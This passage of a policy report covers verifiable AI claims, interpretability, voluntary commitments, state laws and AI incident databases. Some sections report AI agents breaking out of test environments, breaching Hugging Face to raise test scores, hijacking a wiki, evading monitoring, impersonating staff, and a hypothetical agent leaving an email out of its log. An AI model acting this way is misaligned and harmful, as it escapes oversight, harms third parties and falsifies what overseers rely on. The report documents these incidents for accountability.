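Even then, a company could keep extensive logs that do not settle a claim about its system. Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle such a claim or who should write them. In the email example, the gateway delivered four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The log has a valid digital signature, and each entry includes a code calculated from the previous one. These features can help reveal later changes to an entry, but not an email that the agent never recorded.

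Zhao proves this by comparing two versions of March. In one, the agent sent only approved emails. In the other, it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. A verdict that the firm kept its promise would be wrong in the second case, and a verdict that it broke its promise would be wrong in the first, so the only safe answer is "undecidable".

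In an experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues tested the point by introducing 28 omissions and false entries into records. The codes in a log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. A developer's own logs help find faults and reconstruct accidents, but outsiders who want to check the developer also need a record that it does not control.

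### Interpretability

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them why the model gave a particular answer. Interpretability research tries to explain why. In 2020, some of the best-developed methods worked on image classifiers and highlighted the parts of a picture that had most influenced a decision. If the highlighting shows that a classifier recognised a wolf by the snow behind it, users can expect mistakes with other snowy photographs.

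Brundage and colleagues wanted explanations of how a model works to be both understandable and accurate. They worried that convincing but false explanations would lead people to trust an untrustworthy system. Accuracy is difficult to test because researchers who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

That worry still applies to the EU's AI Act, which requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to "correctly interpret" its output but sets no standard for the accuracy of the explanations they receive. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that highlighted pictures and similar tools could satisfy this wording without showing what the model is doing.

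Newer methods measure a model's internal activity directly. A linear probe, for example, is a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern in that activity, such as one that accompanies deception. Seth and Sankarapu describe tests in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. They also describe a contest to discover a model's hidden objectives, in which teams with interpretability tools did better than a team without access to the data. The contest is weaker evidence for the tools because the losing team's lack of data may explain part of the difference.

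These methods matter because testing a model's behaviour has the same weakness as reading an agent's own log. A model that hides an objective during tests produces the same results as one without that objective. Interpretability could in principle distinguish them, but the probes and the contest both required access to the models' internals, which independent evaluators do not routinely get. Evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR have gained more access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, but mainly to test the models' behaviour.

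Seth and Sankarapu also complain that the companies have retreated. Google DeepMind has moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards more practical methods, though Anthropic has continued the ambitious work. The retreat may matter less for outside checks than they suggest. It was partly prompted by evidence that simple probes worked better on practical tasks than a more elaborate technique, and probes are among the tools they want evaluators to use. They propose a pilot in which evaluators could also alter a model's internal activity to see how its answers change, and compare the model before and after training. For now, developers mostly use interpretability to study their own models.

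### Privacy-preserving machine learning

Developers often train models on sensitive data, such as messages or medical records. Privacy-preserving machine learning methods let them do this while exposing less of the data. Brundage and colleagues described three of these methods.

In federated learning, the data stays where it is, for example on people's phones. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes, which a central server combines. The finished model may still have memorised some of the raw data, and a skilled attacker might be able to extract it.

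Differential privacy reduces that risk by adding random noise. Brundage and colleagues explained the idea with a survey, which might ask whether people have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If the share of people who have cheated is q, the expected share of "yes" answers is q/2 + 1/4. So if 40% answer "yes", the researchers can estimate that 30% have cheated, but they cannot tell whether any one person's "yes" is true.

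In the formal definition, a number, ε, measures how much one person's data can affect the result. A method is differentially private if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. In the survey, a cheat answers "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which makes the results less accurate.

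A developer that states its ε makes a much more precise claim than one that promises to respect privacy. But the guarantee is narrower than many people would expect, because it limits only what anyone can learn from a person's presence in the data, not everything the data implies about that person. If a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who took no part.

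The third method, encrypted computation, lets computers process data that they cannot read. One version splits each number into random-looking parts. If two hospitals want to add their patient counts, 7 and 5, without revealing them, the first can split 7 into 20 and −13, and the second can split 5 into −4 and 9. One computer adds 20 and −4 to get 16, and another adds −13 and 9 to get −4. These results add up to the correct total, 12, though neither computer receives either count. An auditor could use such methods to test a secret model without obtaining a copy, but the methods need extra computation and communication.

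By 2020 Microsoft, the open-source group OpenMined and others had published free software for these privacy methods. The main users were large technology companies, because few others had experts in both machine learning and cryptography. The methods can protect people even if no outsider checks them, but a user who wants to rely on them as evidence needs open code or an auditor with access to confirm that the company applied them.

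Outsiders have difficulty checking such claims about general-purpose models because, as Wan and colleagues found, companies disclose little about their training data. If a company does not reveal whose data it used, those people will find it hard to know whether its privacy promises apply to them.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer where a program can run in isolation. Even someone who has taken over the rest of the machine cannot easily read the enclave's data or change its program. iPhones use one to store the facial data that unlocks them. Researchers have found ways to break into some enclaves, but this takes much more effort than breaking into ordinary software.

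In 2020 enclaves were available on general-purpose processors but not on the specialised chips that developers increasingly used for large models. Brundage and colleagues cited a test on a general-purpose processor in which using an enclave increased a small image model's training time from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes for each pass through the data and reduced its accuracy from 92.4% to 90.8%. These losses are small, but makers of AI chips would have to pay for new security features with each new design, and might have to spread that cost over few sales.

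Enclaves are useful to outsiders when the chip can prove what it is running, which it does by signing a statement with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. Google was using this idea in Project Oak, an open-source system in which data has rules about its use attached. An enclave sends data to another enclave only after confirming that the recipient will follow those rules.

The same technique could prevent a company from showing auditors one model and selling another. When the auditors test the model, the enclave calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's numbers or the program that runs it. It calculates the hash again when customers use the model, and the two should match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in 2025 that this was one to four years away. It called the technology "very close" to ready for production,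 but it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough or new ones would be needed.

Companies therefore had working enclaves for protecting data well before outsiders could reliably use them to identify a model. A matching hash would prove only that the company had deployed the model the auditors tested, and the auditors could still have missed something dangerous.

### Measuring computing power

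Developers can estimate the computation used to train a model by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use. For example, 1,000 chips that can each perform 10^14 operations a second would perform about 10^23 operations in 30 days at 40% of capacity.

Two companies could do the same work and report very different amounts of computing power. One might count only the final training run, while the other includes failed runs and earlier experiments. If those used as much computing power as the final run, the second company's figure would be twice as high. A company that builds on an existing model may also leave out the computing power used to train that model. Even an "operation" varies, because chips can calculate with numbers of 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, and more precise calculations need more hardware.

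Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted at least one laboratory to account in detail for all the computing power used in a single project and report whether others could do the same. They were unsure whether a common standard was possible, and did not want to force every developer to produce such detailed accounts. But good accounts could help an auditor find undisclosed work. For example, if a company's chips could have performed 10^25 operations in a year and its declared projects used 60% of that, the auditor could ask about the other 40%.

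*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also suggested that hardware might help countries verify future arms control agreements. Code and data are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that factories must make and inspectors can count. Each chip can also perform only a limited number of operations per second. Computing power is therefore one of the few parts of AI development that a rival could measure from outside.

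Companies already had tools in 2020 to monitor how they used their own chips, but they also disclose little about their computing power. Better measurement would not solve this, because companies could still withhold the figures.

### The limits of verifiable claims

Brundage and colleagues did not expect verifiable claims to guarantee responsible behaviour, partly because narrow claims are easier to check than broad ones, but the public usually cares more about the broad ones. Zhao's version of the firm's promise is checkable partly because it leaves out emails without attachments, so an agent could reveal a client's secret in the text of such an email without breaking the promise. A developer that chooses its own claims can also choose ones that it expects to pass. An auditor can combine many narrow claims into an argument that a system is safe, but must still judge whether they are enough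 to show that it is.

A claim may also go unchecked even when someone could check it. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that people who say they value privacy often choose products for convenience or brand loyalty. They did not think customers should have to do the checking themselves. Few customers could inspect the code of a system like Project Oak, so most would depend on experts, who would need to be paid and given access.

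Finally, proof that a claim is false may not lead anyone to correct the problem. The people most harmed by AI often have little political power, and those who are not customers cannot switch to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues concluded that regulation would have to make developers provide evidence for important claims and restrict some uses of AI where safeguards were inadequate. None of their ten recommendations included a penalty for companies that made false claims.

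## Voluntary commitments and laws from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 and 2024, governments persuaded the leading developers to adopt several of the earlier proposals as public promises, with no penalty for breaking them. The European Union, and then three American states, followed with laws that impose fines.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, includes the government's July 2023 announcement as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

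| What the companies promised | Closest proposal from 2018 to 2020 |
|---|---|
| Test systems before release, partly with independent experts | Red teaming (2020) |
| Share information about risks with companies, governments and researchers | Joint safety research (2019) and incident sharing (2020) |
| Protect unreleased model weights | None, though the 2018 report on malicious use urged developers to learn from computer security |
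| Help outsiders find and report flaws | Bounties (2020) |
| Develop ways to show users that content is AI-generated | None, though OpenAI built detectors for GPT-2's text (2019) |
| Publish each system's abilities, limits and suitable uses | Model cards (2018) |
| Give priority to research on social risks, such as bias and loss of privacy | Privacy-preserving machine learning (2020), in part |
| Use AI to help solve society's greatest problems | The broad aims in companies' ethics principles |

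The voluntary commitments included little that would make a company fall behind a rival. No company agreed to outside audits of its conduct, as opposed to outside tests of its products.

The July version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then available. A company could therefore comply without changing its existing products, and one that never caught up with the leaders would have no obligations. In September the White House changed the scope to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

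### Whether the companies kept their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator they found enough evidence a company had met. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

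The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest (13%). The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for those that joined in September 2023. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the promises suited the first group's existing business better. If so, high scores may reflect what the companies would have done anyway.

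All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies had also promised bounties or similar schemes to help outsiders report flaws, and the average score for this was 34%. That low score is harder to excuse, because companies need to publicize a bounty for people to claim it.

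Marking AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies got the points automatically because they made no models that produced sound or images. The other eight averaged 84%.

A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had promised to report publicly on their systems but had not otherwise agreed to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some points were generous. Every company got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all belonged to a consortium run by a US government agency, although the researchers could not tell whether members shared anything about risks there. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, despite using encryption that prevents the detection of abuse on its platforms.

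An earlier check by MIT Technology Review, a year after the first signing, relied on self-reports from six of the first seven signatories. The magazine found progress on red teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and reporting to the public, a pattern that largely agrees with the later scores.

Wang and colleagues blamed part of the problem on the wording. One promise commits companies "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, and almost any large company could probably point to something it does that qualifies. They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, fit the kind of company making them, and require a public report after, for example, six months. Brundage and colleagues had asked for similar evidence and reporting requirements in 2020.

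### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained more demanding promises from 16 AI developers at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The others were xAI, Mistral, the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Zhipu's signature mattered because no Chinese developer had joined the Partnership on AI since Baidu left. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

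The signatories repeated nearly all of the White House promises. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also promised to publish a safety framework, which explains how a company will handle severe risks from its most capable models. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, explain how it had chosen them and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not keep a risk below the threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

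Seoul signatories promised to stop if their own models were too dangerous, whatever their rivals were doing. The proposals of 2019 and 2020 contain no similar promise, and OpenAI's Charter promised to stop for the sake of a better rival. A company that kept the Seoul promise would accept being careful alone, which is the worst outcome in Askell and colleagues' table of payoffs. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. It could also change its approach later if it publicly explained why, and could withhold commercially sensitive details.

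The frameworks were due by a summit in France in February 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published theirs by then, while xAI had published only a draft. Developers had a worse record on an earlier promise to Britain, which involved giving the government access to unreleased models, a much bigger concession than publishing a document. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given this access in late April 2024.

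### The first laws

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models that are separate from its postponed rules for high-risk uses. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

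The Act describes these duties in broad terms, so in July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. A group of experts he convened then recommended a lighter approach, "trust, but verify". In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, expanded another bill, SB 53, along those lines (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it that September. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after changes that brought it close to California's law.

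| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers covered** | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties normally starting at 10^25 training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Large developers, defined much as in California |
| **Safety framework** | Signatories of the code give one to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where this helps to assess or reduce risks | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
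| **Highest fine** | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **In force** | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Under California's law, a large developer still writes its own framework, as under the Seoul commitments, but the attorney general can now seek a fine if the developer does not follow it. This makes the promises in a framework enforceable in court, unlike the ethical ones that Wagner criticised. However, the threat of a fine gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since vague promises are harder to break. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a developer's models.

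A company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. If skipping a month of safety work let that company release a model before its rivals, the Californian fine would hardly deter it. SB 53 therefore works mainly by making companies' conduct visible, which could increase trust between rivals but does little to make skipping safety work less profitable.

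That was partly the result of lobbying. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill under pressure from the technology industry and gave up provisions on safety and liability.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 researchers for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the basic approach of California's SB 53. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may be wrong, but that waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence by having companies disclose how they manage risks and letting the government check. The report acknowledges that California has not settled important questions, including how detailed the frameworks should be, and that it needs more people able to evaluate what companies submit.

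In its first year, SB 53 proved too narrow to cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California sued under older laws instead. No fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models appears to have become public by early December 2026, and New York could not yet impose any.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026), the act resembles the other two state laws but also requires yearly independent audits. Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

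### Washington and the states

Congress has spent much of its effort on whether states should regulate AI at all. A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another Republican attempt that November, which also failed.

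In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that six months later states were regulating AI more than before. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested each federal attempt to block state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

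Some legislators proposed that states give up their laws in return for a federal one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced part of that plan separately as the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Almost every item on that list goes back to a proposal from 2018 to 2020. Legislators introduced dozens of other AI bills. Saxena (2026) reported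 in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, reports that Anthropic told Congress in June not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. In October Politico published a draft of such a law that Anthropic had been circulating. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

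In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the government would find this power very hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the judgement of the department or independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

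Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks, and would not let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as safe. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules, and its record gives little reason to expect it to act quickly. But Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape their developer's control.

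Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it. The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June, unless one thinks it is rigorous enough to replace the state laws, which its critics deny.

### Whether the promises helped or delayed the laws

Several people involved in the Seoul commitments expected them to lead to regulation. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped to "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 cooperation paper with Askell, called them a significant step towards such regulation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but thought other regulatory measures would obviously have to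 accompany them.

The content of the laws supports this view. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish the same kind of document that companies had promised in Seoul, and the EU's code calls for something similar. Most of the leading developers had already written one, so legislators could require it without inventing a practice or imposing a large new cost. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank usually wary of regulation, approves of the state laws partly because they hold developers to safety commitments.

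Some evidence from Britain supports Hagendorff's opposite fear, that voluntary rules would delay laws. Computer Weekly asked the government whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the lack of access to models, and when it would push for mandatory ones. The government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Wang and colleagues also warned that a public promise can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it changes nothing.

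Evidence that the voluntary commitments delayed legislation in the United States is weaker. The White House announced its commitments as a step towards legislation, and more than three years later Congress had not passed a comparable law. But Congress has struggled to pass AI laws of any kind, and the companies would probably have lobbied against SB 53 even if they had made no promises. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the White House commitments, so governments can legislate without getting voluntary promises first. Europe's fines are also by far the largest.

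The voluntary commitments probably had more effect on what the American laws require than on when they passed. Legislators in California and New York adopted the safety framework, including its main weakness, which is that each company decides how much risk is too much.

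## Sharing AI incidents since 2020

In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers share information about AI failures, including those nobody outside the company knew about. Public databases of AI failures have since grown large, but they mostly contain failures found by journalists. The European and Californian laws require developers to report some of their failures to the authorities.

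### The proposal and its cost

Brundage and colleagues defined an AI incident as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm. They wanted developers to publish case studies of their incidents and explain how they had tried to prevent repeats, as Microsoft had done after its chatbot Tay failed. Other developers could then look for the same fault in their own systems, and outsiders would know what to ask about.

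Companies rarely shared AI incidents because of another collective action problem: a company that reports a failure gets the bad publicity, while others get most of the benefit. Suppose six developers each know of one failure, and a company that reports its failure loses 4 units while each of the other five gains 2. If all six report, each loses 4 and gains 10, for a net gain of 6. But a company that keeps quiet while the others report gains the full 10.

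The 2020 proposal aimed to make reporting incidents less risky for companies. A neutral third party would collect private reports under non-disclosure agreements and remove anything that identified the company. That party or another would run a secure database, which researchers would search for patterns.

If anonymity reduced a company's loss from reporting an incident from 4 to 1, the company would still do slightly better by not reporting. If only contributors could read the reports, companies would do better by reporting, because those that stayed silent would gain nothing. But Brundage and colleagues also wanted developers to reach as broad an audience as possible, and a public database doesn't give companies this reason to contribute.

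Reports are also hard to anonymize when there are only a few leading developers. Readers could often guess the company from the details, and a report without details would teach them little. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that regular reports would show that a company finds and admits failures, but not that it reports all of them.

### Aviation and computer security

Aviation was the main model for sharing AI incidents. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, explained that the industry distinguishes accidents, which cause deaths or substantial damage, from incidents, which only make an accident much more likely. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident unless it burns someone, which makes it an accident. Investigators study both and file their findings in a shared database. McGregor partly credited this practice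 for the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

American pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind, except that pilots gain protection from penalties by reporting. AI developers in 2020 faced few penalties, so nobody could offer them the same incentive.

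McGregor's other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a list of publicly known security flaws that had 141,076 entries in 2020. Each flaw has a number, so people can be sure they are discussing the same one, and other groups refer to these numbers when they rate how severe the flaws are. Software makers have less to gain from silence than AI developers do, because outsiders find many of the flaws and may publish them anyway.

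### How the AI Incident Database works

McGregor built the AI Incident Database at the Partnership on AI, which opened it to the public in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports, mostly articles from the popular, trade and academic press. Anyone can submit a link to a published report for editors to review. The editors group all reports about one event under a single number. Incident 3, for example, began with 18 reports on the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 aircraft, because people disagreed about how far the technology was to blame.

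The database covers harms and near harms from AI systems in use. An AI system only has to be "implicated", as *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) puts it, so editors do not have to establish that it was at fault. Many incident titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly". Editors can record a new event as a variant of an earlier incident if the two have very similar causes and harms.

McGregor expected product managers, engineers and company risk officers to consult the database before launching a product. A risk officer at a social network about to add automatic translation could search for "translate" and find 40 reports. Some concerned a man who was arrested because his post saying "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them." The officer might then label every translation as machine-generated.

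The database's design reflects disagreements among the Partnership's members. McGregor left incidents untitled at first because he expected companies and non-profits to struggle to agree on titles. The Partnership had once considered endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition, but dropped the idea because members disagreed about whether anyone should improve the technology for use on people. McGregor therefore let different groups add their own taxonomies, or sets of categories, the first of which appeared in 2021. A fairness campaign and a business consultancy can classify the same incident differently, and users can search by either system.

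The Responsible AI Collaborative, a separate non-profit formed to develop the database, now runs it. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) announced a one-year trial in which AI safety and compliance organisations would become partners, with early access to the data and direct input into the database's development. The trial could pay for more editors, but it also gives influence to firms that sell advice on AI risk.

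### What the numbers measure

By 2024 the AI Incident Database held over 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). These reports covered far fewer incidents. The database contained 874 incidents on 13 January 2025, when they were all downloaded for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025). By mid-November 2026 it had reached incident number 1828. The table uses these numbers and the quarterly summaries by Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors.

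| Period | Incident numbers | New incidents | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 | 60 |

The table shows when editors added incidents, some of which had happened years before, so it does not show that AI did almost twice as much harm per month in late 2026 as a year earlier. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warned that clusters partly reflect what editors chose to research. After reading about fake videos in Kosovo's election, he searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. In the previous quarter, he had run similar searches across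 the Balkans.

Counting incidents by the year they happened helps with the delay, but not with the other problems. RockCyber, a security consultancy, cites figures from Stanford's AI Index of 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that the totals for past years keep changing as editors find more cases. If AI use grew by more than 55% in that time, incidents per use fell.

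Incidents also vary widely in size. Discord's moderation software wrongly banned more than 8,000 users in July 2026, which counts as one incident. So does a scam in which someone used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask its owners for vet's fees. The count leaves out failures that no journalist hears about.

The database is especially weak on failures that developers find before release. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the database's incidents, classifies only 2% of them as occurring before deployment and 51% as intentional. These percentages depend on the language model's judgement, but Atherton's own grouping shows a similar pattern. Of the 148 incidents from May to July, 52 were scams or attempts at political influence, and only 11 involved AI agents or cybersecurity. The database therefore mainly documents what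 people do with AI after its release, whereas the private reports that Brundage and colleagues wanted would have covered what goes wrong inside the companies.

### Other public collections

The other well-known collection of this kind is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the two as similar because both draw mainly on news and trade media, accept and review public submissions, and share their data freely. AIAAIC also includes controversies, so a system can be listed because people object to it. Both collections miss failures that never reach the press.

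The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, relies much more on software. Its AI Incidents Monitor processes news articles and had found about 17,600 incidents and hazards (events that could have led to harm but did not) by September 2026, nearly ten times the AI Incident Database's total. The OECD noted that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news, which shows how much the raw count depends on media attention.

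Automation also leads to the inclusion of weakly supported claims that a human editor might have held until they were confirmed. In one case, an anonymous source claimed that a company had replaced most of its programmers with an AI model. The monitor's software classified the claim as an incident, though it also described the information as "unverified and anonymous".

In February 2025 the OECD proposed a common framework for reporting incidents, with 29 items of information, seven of them mandatory. If databases and regulators all used it, researchers could combine their records and remove duplicates. But a common format does not give companies any more reason to report incidents.

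These databases have succeeded as a public record. They have lasted, they are free, and researchers and journalists rely on them. McGregor also wanted to stop companies from repeating one another's mistakes, but there is much less evidence that this has happened. For example, lawyers keep filing documents with invented citations, although the database has many earlier cases. Some repetition is inevitable as more people use AI, so the database may still have prevented some failures, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

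### What developers disclose

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a serious failure at a leading developer that became public. It happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, hundreds of AI agents coordinated on a message board and broke into Hugging Face to improve their test results.

Hugging Face reported the breach in mid-July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had caused it (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). On 26 August OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a technical report and a link to an investigation by the research group METR. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, weeks before the breach, the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models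 were escaping from their test environments.

This is roughly the kind of case study that Brundage and colleagues had asked for, and the outside investigation went further than they had proposed. But OpenAI acknowledged its role only after the victim had reported the attack. It was also slower to disclose a related case, in which agents took over another organisation's website, as Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. One thorough report is therefore weak evidence of how many other failures a company has kept to itself.

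Mills reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many not yet public, including some in which models had escaped from test environments or tried to avoid monitoring. OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and had recently disclosed that its agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Altman admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

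These figures are not comparable with the AI Incident Database's total because they include failed attempts and tests in which the companies tried to make models misbehave, and most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone. Still, if there were 20,000 incidents and one in a hundred belonged in a public database, that would be 200, about as many as the database added between August and mid-November.

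Developers also disclose some failures as statistics. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a test it could complete only by escaping. Rivals can learn from such a figure how common a problem is, and they could learn from a series of them whether it is getting worse. But these figures lack the details a case study would give, such as which safeguard failed and how the developer fixed it.

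The affected organisation again disclosed another case that autumn. In October, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, was running several models as agents when the agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI reported in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) that the agents had reached no private data. By mid-November the AI Incident Database had listed the case as incident 1828. Epoch AI did not name the models or their developers because it had not confirmed which were involved. Readers therefore cannot tell which company should learn from the incident.

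Both cases became public because the agents reached somebody else's systems. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but developers' incentives would lead us to expect one. Once a victim knows about a failure, silence no longer protects the developer's reputation and may damage it further. The developer has no such reason to disclose a failure that stays inside its own computers.

### Reporting duties in law

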